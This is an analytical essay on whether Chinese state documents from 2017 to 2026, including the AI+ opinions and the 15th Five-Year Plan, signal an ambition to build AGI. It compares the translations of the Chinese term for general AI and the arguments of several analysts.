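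In ChinaTalk's article on whether China is racing to AGI, written as a debate between two invented people, the sceptic objects that the megaproject never produced "some giant cluster". This is weak evidence about intentions in 2018, when hardly anyone, even among people who openly wanted AGI, was building giant clusters to train a single model. The project's range of subjects is better evidence, because a ministry that understood the 2017 plan as an order to build AGI would probably not have spread its flagship project over exam marking, steel furnaces and sick livestock. The full texts of the 2018, 2020 and 2022 calls never use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

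The industry ministry's response to the plan, a three-year action plan, was even more practical. In DigiChina's *Translation*, it centres on bringing AI into manufacturing. The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018) lists "landmark AI products", intelligent sensors and neural network chips among the action plan's aims.

Still, the science ministry showed some interest in more general systems. On 12 August 2022, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it invited proposals for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It wanted teams to train models with 100 billion parameters or more on thousand-node clusters built from Chinese chips, and to match the world's best results on recognized tests. It would fund up to eight projects for a year, then keep funding the best. It also encouraged bidders to try original and "disruptive" designs aimed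 at higher intelligence. Under another task, it offered young scientists up to 5 million yuan each for work that included the theory of "more general" AI.

According to the Jamestown Foundation, the ministry, the Ministry of Education and the Beijing city government helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. So central officials were funding at least one laboratory that openly sought AGI, while most of their megaproject went to other work. This fits the dual-track reading better than the application reading, though a single institute does not amount to a national race.

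### Where the term comes from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the English term "AGI" in the early 2000s. Hannas and Chang told Kuo in their interview for *The Diplomat* that a colleague of Goertzel's, Pei Wang, proposed *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the same idea. The Chinese term literally means "general artificial intelligence". Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because he feared people would misread the initials "GAI".

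The term therefore began as a name for AGI, which Hannas and Chang define loosely as an agent's ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. They regard the matter as settled because the writers they studied use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. Examples are easy to find. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese journal article, puts "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. The Beijing institute's brochure states that international scholars call *tongyong rengong zhineng* "AGI".

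But Pei Wang built the term from ordinary words. *Tongyong* is the usual Chinese adjective for anything general-purpose, and officials can put it in front of "artificial intelligence" without having heard of Wang or Goertzel. The science ministry used it in this everyday way in the megaproject. In the 2020 call, the ministry requested a general-purpose technique for checking the quality of factory products. The consultation draft of the first call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, included "general-type" perception that would keep working when conditions changed, and the final version replaced this with "adaptive" perception. The phrase "more general" AI in the 2022 call implies that generality is a matter of degree, which fits general-purpose systems better than a threshold like AGI.

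CSET's own publications have translated the term inconsistently. CSET's translator gave an essay by Song-Chun Zhu, who founded the Beijing institute, the English title *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. According to a note, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI" rather than AI that resembles human cognition. Zhu's institute, however, equates the Chinese term with AGI.

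The same note refers readers to *China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 CSET report by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues. In the executive summary, they reject the term "AGI" as ambiguous, along with its usual association with human-level machine intelligence. They prefer "general AI", meaning broadly capable AI that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations. But Hannas and Chang use "AGI" freely in the later interview.

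Hannas and Chang have good evidence that the Chinese term is a normal translation of "AGI", but they have not shown that officials who use it have human-level AI in mind. Both terms can be vague. A Chinese engineer who writes "AGI" in brackets may mean a machine that can do whatever people can, or a model that handles text, images and speech, and many American engineers are no more precise.

Chan argues that officials usually don't. Local governments have used the term in the titles of AI policies, including measures that the city of Beijing issued in 2023. Chan finds that these policies offer the same support for computing, data, models and applications as any other AI policy, so that "AI" and "AGI" seem almost interchangeable. Chinese entrepreneurs are often clearer. When DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng named AGI as the company's goal, he used the English letters in a Chinese sentence. Eddie Wu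 of Alibaba described AGI as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities" and expected AI to improve itself after reaching that point. These examples help to establish what those companies want. They also suggest that Chinese speakers can refer to AGI unambiguously, which central documents have not done.

### The Politburo and its interpreters

The best test of the two translations is a readout that the Politburo published in late April 2023. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post on the blog of the research organization GovAI, quotes the relevant line:

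要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险。

Translated into English, the sentence is that officials should attach importance to the development of general AI, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. It uses the same verb for development and risk prevention, and includes no date, budget or responsible agency. It also doesn't define "general AI", and Heide notes that the right translation of the Chinese term depends on context.

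ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and both of ChinaTalk's debaters appeal to this. The sceptic thinks the leaders may mostly have had large language models in mind. The believer replies that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo must at least have discussed human-level AI before choosing such a term. This is plausible, but the Politburo could have discussed human-level AI without deciding to build it. Heide's conclusion falls between the two. He saw a clear shift in policy towards the kind of AI that DeepMind and OpenAI were developing, but the leaders could have made that shift without sharing those companies' beliefs about where the technology would lead.

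Party newspapers then explained the term. Heide reports that the *Economic Daily* quoted the Politburo and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This describes much more than a chatbot that can also write code, but the definition does not require the system to match humans.

A couple of months after the meeting, the *People's Daily* ran an article whose title repeated the Politburo's words about attaching importance to general AI. In the central passage, which Chan quotes, the writer divides AI into two kinds. Specialized AI can complete only particular tasks with a particular set of algorithms. General AI, "also known as strong AI", can draw inferences and apply lessons from one case to others, as people do. For example, it can take in text, images and speech and combine them. Given a new task, it can recall related experience,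 apply what it knows and solve the problem creatively.

Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both cite this article as evidence for the modest meaning, because it contrasts general AI with specialized AI and doesn't mention machines that outthink people. The sceptic adds that it describes general AI as still in its "early stages". These points are fair, but the article also uses the term "strong AI" and compares the machine's reasoning with a person's, which favours the more ambitious meaning. The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 for the idea that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, and people in AI have since used it loosely to mean human-level AI. A writer who wanted to tell officials that the Politburo only meant versatile software would not have needed the term or the comparison.

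The example about text, images and speech could describe the multimodal models that companies were already building in 2023. "Early stages" could mean either that chatbots were the first examples of general AI or that general AI was still far off. On balance, the passage describes something more ambitious than "general-purpose AI" suggests to an English reader, but less ambitious than AGI as most technologists understand it. The system learns and reasons in a human way, but the writer never claims that it will match people across nearly all cognitive work, let alone surpass them.

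That makes the article uncertain evidence of the Politburo's view. It appeared in the Party's main newspaper and referred directly to the meeting, so officials would have treated it as a reliable explanation. But the leaders did not write it, and its author may have understood AI better or worse than they did. The article shows that in 2023 the Party press could mention "strong AI" as an ordinary technical synonym, without presenting it as a historic turning point or as something another country might achieve first.

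The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology evidently took general AI to be one promising new industry among several. It grouped general AI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, and made it a focus of a new funding round. According to ChinaTalk, the projects the ministry described would set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train large models, by 2025. American companies were by then building clusters of around 100,000.

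The number of chips might reflect what the industry ministry thought it could get, since American export controls had made the best ones scarce. But in August 2022 the science ministry, without using the term for AGI, had already asked for software that could train models across a thousand nodes, each of which would normally hold several chips. The industry ministry adopted the Politburo's new term but, as far as these figures show, did not ask for more computing power than the state had sought before.

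## The 2025 "AI+" opinions

By the time the AI+ opinions came out on 26 August 2025, the Politburo had used the Chinese term for AGI in public, and Beijing and Anhui had put it in the titles of local policies. The State Council left the term out of the opinions, and even the word *tongyong* ("general") appears nowhere in the Chinese text. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* called the absence of AGI a "glaring omission", but an article from the Jamestown Foundation concluded that the opinions had made AGI part of China's plans for modernization.

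### From Internet+ to AI+

The name comes from "Internet+", a campaign that began in 2015 to bring ordinary businesses online. Its purpose was to spread a technology that already worked. Restaurants, nail salons and drivers joined platforms such as WeChat, Meituan and Didi, where they could take orders and payments. Sheehan, who saw the campaign firsthand, believes it sped up the wave of internet start-ups that followed.

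The "Internet+" and "AI+" campaigns overlapped. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016, translated by CSET) encouraged companies to use AI in smart homes, self-driving cars, wearable devices and robots. *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) traces the "AI+" label from that plan through local trials. Shanghai opened a pilot zone in 2019 for AI in manufacturing, transport and other fields, and Beijing's city government promoted "AI+health" in 2020. The premier used the label in the annual work reports of 2024 and 2025.

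Local officials were therefore using the slogan years before ChatGPT, which makes it unlikely that AI+ began as a cover for an AGI programme. But this history also limits what readers can infer from the silence on AGI, because a campaign to spread AI would probably leave AGI out even if another part of the government were working on it.

The CSET translation, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), lists six areas of application.

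| Area | What the opinions call for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science, AI tools for engineers, new methods in philosophy and social science |
| Industry | AI in factories, farms and services; companies built around AI from the start |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars, robots and wearables; apps for companionship as well as efficiency |
| Livelihoods | Virtual teachers, health assistants, care for the elderly, AI in jobs that lack workers |
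| Governance | Government services, disaster warnings, policing, monitoring of online information |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

Trivium China connects this list to China's ageing population. About 22% of Chinese people are over 60, and forecasts put the share at 32.5% by 2035. With fewer workers, the economy can keep growing only if each worker produces more, and an explainer from the NDRC, the state's economic planner, presents AI+ as a way to achieve this. Trivium concludes that China's real AI race is against its own demographic and economic problems. That explains the attention to elder care and labour shortages, but it isn't evidence against AGI ambition, since AGI would be a very good solution to a labour shortage if the leaders thought they could have it soon.

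### What the targets leave undefined

The opinions set targets for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications: over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. An agent is software that carries out tasks with some independence. The 2035 target, which has no figure, is for China to have "fully entered" a new stage of an intelligent economy and society.

The Chinese text uses the same word, 普及率 (how widespread something is), for both the 2027 and 2030 targets. CSET's translation renders it as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The translation also omits "and other applications" from both targets, which makes the category look more clearly defined in English than in Chinese.

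The larger difficulty is that the opinions do not explain what their percentages are percentages of. Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025), in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, took the 70% to mean adoption within the six areas. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* took it to mean 70% of people in China. *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), from the Chinese technology outlet Synced, took the 90% to cover nearly every industry and organization and most individual users. The United States Studies Centre in Australia found no guidance on measurement.

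The choice affects how hard the target is to meet. China Electronics News (2025), a trade paper, counts AI phones, internet-connected cars and smart homes as smart devices. People replace their phones every few years, so a target for AI phones could largely be met through routine replacement. Putting working agents into 70% of Chinese companies by 2027 would be far harder. The trade paper described the 70% as an "optimistic estimate", and Sheehan thinks the targets are close to impossible and "more gestural than actual".

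Later statistics do little to settle the matter. According to China Innovation Watch, 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up from 17.6% a year earlier. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that in late 2026 the NDRC put the overall penetration of AI in key industries above 80%. That is higher than the 2027 goal, but the figure covers AI of every kind in a selected group of industries, so it does not measure the same thing as the target. Lower levels of government are also taking up the 90% target. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) adopts it for the city almost word for word.

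Under any of these definitions, the targets concern how many people or organizations use AI and set no standard for how capable it should be. China could reach 90% with models no better than those of 2025. Synced cited an estimate by METR, an American research organization, that the abilities of AI agents were then doubling about every seven months, and suggested that 90% adoption would follow naturally from this progress. But the opinions themselves don't predict what AI will be able to do by 2027, 2030 or 2035.

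### The sentence on jobs

One sentence in a passage on new ways of working deals with the danger that AI will put people out of work. Sheehan had not seen a higher-level Chinese document address this danger directly. In his translation, officials should strengthen "employment risk assessments of AI applications", steer innovation resources towards fields that create jobs, and reduce the impact on employment.

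CSET translates the first point differently, with officials using AI to assess employment risks. The Chinese is a string of nouns that can be read either way, but Sheehan's version fits better with the end of the sentence, where the harm to employment clearly comes from AI. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had protested against Baidu's driverless taxis, and Sheehan had heard rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of AI and unemployment.

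The proposed remedy, moving investment towards industries that hire people, might soften the effects of ordinary automation but would achieve little if machines could do nearly all cognitive work. The drafters therefore seem to have had ordinary automation in mind. But this is only weak evidence of what they expect, because a government that foresaw mass unemployment would have good reasons not to say so in a directive meant to build enthusiasm for AI.

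### Models, computing power and research

The passages most relevant to frontier AI are in the second half, under "Strengthening Basic Support Capabilities". In a four-sentence paragraph on models, the State Council calls for basic research in AI theory, "multi-path technology exploration" and new underlying architectures. It also wants more efficient ways to train and run models, better performance on complex tasks, and a system for testing what models can do. Trivium China interprets the interest in efficiency as an attempt to get around American chip controls.

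The paragraph on computing power supports Chinese AI chips and their accompanying software. It directs officials to "accelerate" the technology and construction of ultra-large computing clusters, and calls for cloud computing that is cheap and easy for everyone to use. The opinions take an "application-oriented approach" to data but also support synthetic data, which developers can use to train models when human-made material runs short. Other paragraphs call for long-term "patient capital" and "unconventional" ways of training leading scientists, and encourage researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories".

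The opinions include AI for science among the applications, calling for large scientific models, shared datasets and AI-driven methods that speed up discoveries "from zero to one", meaning original breakthroughs rather than improvements to existing technology. This could require very advanced AI, but that AI could still be narrow. For example, a system that predicts protein shapes can change biology without being able to do anything else. Sheehan admitted not knowing whether a directive could speed up such work. A directive might help if the main obstacles were university rules or a shortage of computing power, but not if they were technical limits in the AI itself.

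The application reading does not easily explain these passages. A government that wants to put existing AI into clinics and factories needs datasets, trained staff and affordable computing much more than it needs new model architectures or research along several technical paths at once. The application reading can still hold in a milder form, in which Beijing puts applications first and also pays for research. But that version differs from the dual-track reading only in emphasis, and the dual-track reading explains the research passages more naturally. One line in the science section even describes the two tracks as helping each other, with research leading to new applications and demand for applications prompting breakthroughs.

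The opinions, however, set percentages and deadlines for adoption but not for research on models, and Sheehan found that most of the suggestions on data, computing power and talent repeated existing policy. Frontier research also does not have to aim at AGI. "Multi-path" exploration would suit a government that wanted several routes to AGI, as CSET argues China does, but it would equally suit one that worried about relying on large language models, which need the chips that China has most trouble getting.

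### Scarce resources as evidence

Sheehan reads the AI+ campaign as a whole, rather than its wording, as a sign that applications remain the leadership's priority. He grants that analysts such as Julian Gewirtz are right to ask whether the public focus on applications could be a smoke screen. But China has a limited supply of money, chips, skilled people and official attention, and he expected AI+ to be the Party's largest effort to mobilize them in the coming years. If the leaders cared most about AGI, sending those resources to applications would leave less for their main goal. He also quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote on WeChat that the next stage of generative AI "isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!"

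This is better evidence than phrasing, because wording doesn't commit any resources. It is stronger evidence if the resources could have gone to frontier research instead. Chips could have, since a chip running customer-service agents can't train a new model at the same time. So could good engineers, who are in short supply everywhere. But a county hospital's budget or a provincial transport official's working hours would be of little use to a laboratory trying to build AGI. The opinions also don't divide chips between training models and running them, or set a budget for either.

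Sheehan's doubts about the campaign weaken the argument further. Besides local governments' lack of money, he pointed to investors' loss of trust in the authorities and to how much harder it is to fit AI into a factory than it was to fit online ordering into a restaurant. If he is right, AI+ will take fewer resources away from frontier work than its ambitions suggest. The campaign is still good evidence that Beijing asks the country to put applications first, but it is weaker evidence of how much effort goes into frontier work.

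### The argument that the opinions are about AGI

Matthew Johnson makes the strongest claims that the opinions show AGI ambition, in an article the Jamestown Foundation published on 1 October 2025. He argues that Beijing's AI strategy has two inseparable parts: frontier breakthroughs, which would give the state its own general intelligence free of foreign control, and wide deployment, which would bring growth and political legitimacy. The opinions link models and agents to goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and the 2035 goal supports the Party's aim of "basically realizing" socialist modernization by that year. Johnson concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark".

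The article supports this with quotations from the opinions. The table compares what each quotation refers to in the document with how Johnson interprets it.

| Quoted from the opinions | What it refers to there | Johnson's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reshape production and daily life | AI's effects on the economy and society | AGI is now part of long-term national planning |
| Smart devices and agents | AI phones, cars, robots and wearables; software that carries out tasks | "Applied AGI" |
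| Large models for science | Models and datasets for researchers | An "AGI-adjacent" capability |
| AI-native enterprises | Companies whose structure and operations are "based on AI" | Companies with logics "rooted in general intelligence" |
| "Model as a Service", "Agent as a Service" | Ways of selling access to models and agents | The backbone of future applications |
| Human-machine symbiosis in governance | City infrastructure, rural access, government services | Agents extended into administration and security |

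None of the quoted phrases mentions AGI. The ones about agents and models sold as services have some connection with general-purpose AI, since many agents run on large language models built for a wide range of tasks. China will need capable models of that kind to meet its targets. But an agent that can fill in a customs form is a long way from AGI, and the link between the two is Johnson's inference.

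The line on AI-native enterprises is the clearest case. The Chinese text has 基于人工智能, "based on AI", and the CSET translation matches it. Johnson's paraphrase replaces AI with general intelligence, so a reader who relied on the article would misunderstand what the State Council had asked for.

Johnson makes a similar inference from a meeting that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) held in June 2025. In the readout, the ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", which Johnson takes to mean that AGI had become part of the operating system of industrial strategy. But "general" here describes a model that can do many jobs, as opposed to one built for a single industry such as steelmaking. A company can use a general-purpose model without anyone having built AGI.

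*PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes Johnson for relying on the disputed Chinese term without properly addressing how to translate it. The objection is reasonable for Johnson's evidence from Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai, whose policies use the term, but it does not apply to the opinions, which do not use it.

Johnson could reply that a directive should be read alongside other documents, as area specialists do. Four months before the opinions, Xi had urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, and several local governments had their own AGI programmes. But if other texts supply all the evidence about AGI, the opinions add none, and their omission of AGI needs an explanation, because the Politburo itself had used the term. The drafters may have left it out because it had no place in a plan about adoption. That explanation would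 be compatible with some interest in AGI but hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI had become a national benchmark.

The article also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who calls AGI a certainty, and reports that the investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua University professor to build an AGI venture. These are signs of what Chinese companies and investors want. Johnson presents them as private capital conforming to the Party's wishes, but Alibaba and Shanda have their own commercial reasons to pursue AGI.

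Johnson's argument that Beijing is pursuing frontier research and deployment together is stronger, because the passages on theory, architectures and computing clusters support it.

### What the industry ministry did with them

MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the first detailed plan for factories, followed four months later. MIIT and seven other bodies finished it on 25 December 2025 and published it on 7 January 2026. By 2027, they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and they want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses that other firms can copy.

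The word "general" reappears, but in a target for using models in factories. The measures don't specify how capable these models must be. Most of the document is even more practical. One appendix goes through manufacturing industry by industry, covering such details as cement kiln control, yarn tension in textile mills and tea roasting. The other advises companies that are just starting to consider renting computing power from the cloud, and to try writing better prompts before they pay to retrain a model.

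The ministries also support frontier research. They back breakthroughs in high-end chips for training models, and plan key laboratories to explore "brain-inspired intelligence and world models". A world model is a system that learns how its surroundings change and respond to actions, and some researchers regard such models as a step towards AGI. The laboratories get one sentence in a document with 21 numbered points and two long appendices. But upgrading industrial equipment such as cement kilns does not require them, so their inclusion suggests that officials understood the opinions as permission for longer-range work too.

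The measures call for the "self-evolution capabilities of software" in a passage about upgrading conventional software so that programs can reorganize their own modules and run better. A technologist could easily misread this phrase too, taking it to mean AI that improves itself, an idea central to many forecasts of AGI.

Other plans dealt only with applications. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued opinions on AI agents, introduced to the press in the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). In October MIIT published a plan for the software industry. The plan's targets for 2028 are AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship agent applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State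 Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). A day earlier, a State Council meeting had called for application-driven technical innovation.

### Results by late 2026

At a news conference on 3 November 2026, the NDRC described the campaign's results so far. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported that China had built more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, which use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reported that more than 8,000 local medical institutions had connected to cloud services that use AI to analyse scans, and that AI agents could now review contracts, file customs and tax declarations and assess insurance claims on their own. By December, China had over 30 national pilot bases where companies can test industrial uses of AI, Xinhua reported.

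All of these figures come from officials or state media. The factory and clinic numbers are running totals, so they don't show how much happened because of the opinions, and they count installations rather than benefits. *Implications of the AI+ Manufacturing Initiative*, published by USCBC, an association of American companies that do business in China, warned of "performative adoption", in which firms install AI mainly for show. It also predicted that tight budgets and companies' habit of keeping data within separate departments would slow the campaign.

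Song-Chun Zhu, the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, openly pursues AGI. In October, he hosted an episode of a *People's Daily* programme about AI+, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). The Party's newspaper evidently saw no conflict between his research and the push for applications. Zhu also sits on a national political advisory body, so the choice of host may reflect his standing more than any official view of AGI.

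At the NDRC's news conference, officials also promised more basic research and original innovation over the next five years. But in the same *China Daily* report, Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, the Development Research Center, said that the main obstacles to using AI widely in manufacturing were the need for good data and very high reliability, the differences between production lines, and the excessive cost of projects, rather than the limits of large models. If Yang is right, China could get much closer to its adoption targets without better frontier models, and Johnson's two pillars are easier to separate than the article suggests.

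## AGI in the Five-Year Plans

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the State Council drafted and the legislature adopted on 12 March 2026, mentions AGI in one clause of twelve Chinese characters. Less than seven months earlier, the State Council had left the term out of the AI+ opinions, a document of lower standing. Writing before the plan was adopted, Rebecca Arcesati expected it to concentrate on spreading AI through the economy and making China less dependent on foreign chips. Her description fits most of the plan's AI content but does not cover the AGI clause, which foreign readers argued about most.

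### From a field of science to a national programme

The 14th plan, from March 2021, treats AI mainly as a science. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Tech Related Chinese National Strategies* lists AI as one of seven frontier fields, which include quantum technology, semiconductors and clinical medicine. The plan's short entry on AI, which Pekingnology's *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035* prints in Chinese and English, does not mention AGI. Triolo points out that the drafters wrote the plan before the American chip controls and before generative AI became the main field of competition.

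The 15th plan still lists AI among the frontier sciences. It also devotes most of three chapters to AI: one on computing power, algorithms and data; one on applications; and one on rules.

| | 14th plan (2021) | 15th plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a frontier science | Basic theory, specialized chips, open-source platforms for deep learning | High-performance chips and their software, new model architectures, explainable algorithms, safety |
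| Kinds of AI named | Systems for reasoning, images, speech, video and language | Multimodal AI, agents, embodied and swarm intelligence, large models, general AI |
| Mentions of AI, by Chorzempa's count | 6 | 52 |

None of the 15th plan's 20 main indicators measures AI. The closest are growth in research spending, which should exceed 7% a year, and core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. The plan marks both as "anticipatory", meaning the government expects the result but has not bound itself to it. Grain capacity and forest cover, by contrast, have binding targets.

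### What 52 mentions can show

Chorzempa concluded that AI had gone from a minor part of the government's ambitions to a key one. The count supports this, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* also found more than 50 mentions. The plan now mentions AI in passages on schools, clinics, foreign trade and market regulation, so many more officials have some reason to act on it.

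The count is much less useful as evidence about AGI. A single box on the AI+ initiative contains the Chinese word for AI 17 times (seven of them in headings), about a third of Chorzempa's total. Counting also gives a mention of an AI phone the same weight as a mention of AGI. It can also miss the most relevant passages. In its entry on brain science, the plan calls for building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统), which a search of the Chinese text for "artificial intelligence" would miss because the phrase omits "artificial".

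The number of mentions also doesn't show how eager the plan sounds. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", at a time when Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that many researchers noticed an air of confidence. Both impressions could be right, since a government can be confident about its technology but careful about what it promises.

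### The clause and its neighbours

The clause is in the second section of chapter 12, which is about improving models and algorithms. The section begins with basic theory, better model architectures and more efficient training. Then comes this sentence:

鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径。

Translated literally, the sentence calls for encouraging technical innovation in areas such as multimodality, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and for exploring development paths for general artificial intelligence. Swarm intelligence means the coordinated behaviour of many machines or programs, such as a fleet of drones. The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific models, using valuable applications to get them adopted and improved. The preceding section mentions very large computing clusters.

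English versions of the AGI clause differ in small ways that affect its meaning. Schaefer translated it in Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, and Costigan in the DigiChina forum. Zilan Qian gives another version in the ChinaTalk article *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Xinhua, the state news agency, published its own in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) on 5 March, when the draft went to the legislature. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, provides a full English text in *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

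| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| Xinhua | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" |
| Schaefer | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Costigan | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |
| Qian | "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" |
| EUCLERA | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |

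Schaefer's translation is the most literal. Three of the others add "toward", which makes general AI sound like a destination. The Chinese has no such word and could also refer to ways of developing something that already exists. The EUCLERA translation adds "actively", which is not in the Chinese either. The plan does use "actively explore" (积极探索) elsewhere, for the use of digital technology to improve local health care, so anyone relying on the EUCLERA translation would think the drafters were equally enthusiastic about AGI.

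Xinhua's choice of "artificial general intelligence" is evidence against treating "general-purpose AI" as the only correct translation. The evidence isn't decisive, since its translators did not write the plan and may have used the usual English equivalent without much thought.

### Whether this was the first mention

Schaefer called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document, but the same term, 通用人工智能, appears in the 2017 plan, which is also a major document.

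The claim can be defended if the emphasis falls on "explicit". In 2017, "general" could describe the mathematical models instead of the AI, and DigiChina's translators seem to have read it that way. The 2026 clause doesn't allow that reading, because only "development paths" follows the term. The term has also moved from a list of research topics to its own, mild instruction. But the words had already appeared in 2017, so "first" is wrong if it refers to the words themselves. It is safer to say that the 15th plan is the first Five-Year Plan to name AGI.

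Anyone who finds the new clause alarming but the old phrase harmless needs some further reason to think that the term meant only versatile software in 2017 but means human-level AI in 2026.

### Whether separate listing proves a separate meaning

Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, grants that in 2017 the term "general AI" could safely be taken to mean general-purpose AI. But the 2026 plan mentions general AI in one sentence and general-purpose large models in the next. Qian takes this as a sign that the drafters regard them as separate tracks, and concludes that the term can no longer be assumed to mean general-purpose AI.

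The first half of this argument is fairly strong. In the two sentences, officials are to "explore" paths for general AI but to "promote" general-purpose models. By March 2026 Chinese companies were selling such models worldwide, so there was little left to explore about whether they could be built. "General AI" in this plan therefore probably means something beyond the large models of the time.

The AGI clause does not make clear how far beyond current AI the term extends. Items in a Chinese plan often overlap, as they do in the sentence containing this clause. A warehouse robot that understands speech and images and carries out tasks by itself is multimodal, embodied and an agent, so listing these separately does not imply that they are unrelated technologies. There is also a wide range of capability between a 2026 chatbot and a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.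 The system that the *People's Daily* described in 2023, which draws on past experience to solve unfamiliar problems, would fall within that range.

The word for "general," *tongyong*, is weak evidence of AGI ambition, because the plan also uses it to describe quantum computers that can run any program and standard computers for satellites.

Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and says that "general" refers to the tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions stress human-like intelligence. But Costigan also infers from the word "pathways" that the clause describes a longer-term goal, and treats it as official recognition that AGI is worth pursuing. This second interpretation is hard to reconcile with the translation, because AI with many uses was already common. Still, Costigan's main conclusion, that Beijing accepts AGI as a proper subject for researchers without staking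 the country's future on it, could be true whichever English term is better.

The LessWrong commenter who doubted the translation added that the English words "artificial general intelligence" don't imply a machine better than people at everything either, only one that is competent in many domains. This is a useful caution for both sides of the translation dispute, which often assumes that the English term has one fixed meaning.

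"AGI" is a fair translation here, provided that readers don't assume OpenAI's or Anthropic's definition. The drafters had in mind something more general than existing models and were unsure how to achieve it. We can't tell from this sentence whether they were thinking of human-level AI.

### Where the drafters may have found their ideas

Qian also reports that many Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will be enough for AGI. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of embodied AI at Tsinghua University, describes three stages on the way to AGI: language models interact with people, agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally machines with bodies interact with the physical world. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao also considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation.

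If the drafters shared this outlook, the four technologies listed just before general AI could be the paths they wanted people to explore. Qian points to similar language in earlier speeches. In a 2025 speech on AGI, Ya-qin Zhang of Tsinghua linked agent swarms to collective intelligence. In 2024, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described fusing generalist and specialist models as the path to AGI. His description resembles the plan's pairing of general-purpose and industry models.

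The resemblance is real, but the planners had closer sources for both phrases. They could have taken swarm intelligence from the 2017 plan and the two kinds of model from the industry ministry's meeting in June 2025. The ministry may have got the second idea from Zhou or from what companies were selling. Scientists who want AGI probably did influence the sentence, since somebody had to suggest the term, but the planners did not necessarily adopt their reasons.

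The passages on robots suggest that the planners had more practical reasons. The plan lists embodied intelligence among the future industries that should become new sources of growth, along with fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 6G mobile networks. It calls for training grounds where robots can practise, and for embodied AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. General AI is not on the list, although the industry ministry had put it alongside humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces a few years earlier. Qian, too, thinks the state probably supports embodied AI because it is worried about the low birth rate and the shrinking workforce.

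Qian's overall judgement is that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

### What "explore" commits officials to

The plan gives different instructions for technologies that a serious attempt to build AGI might need.

| Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials, biomanufacturing | Take "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
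| Brain-inspired general intelligence system | Build (构建) |
| AI theory and core technology | Speed up breakthroughs (加快突破) |
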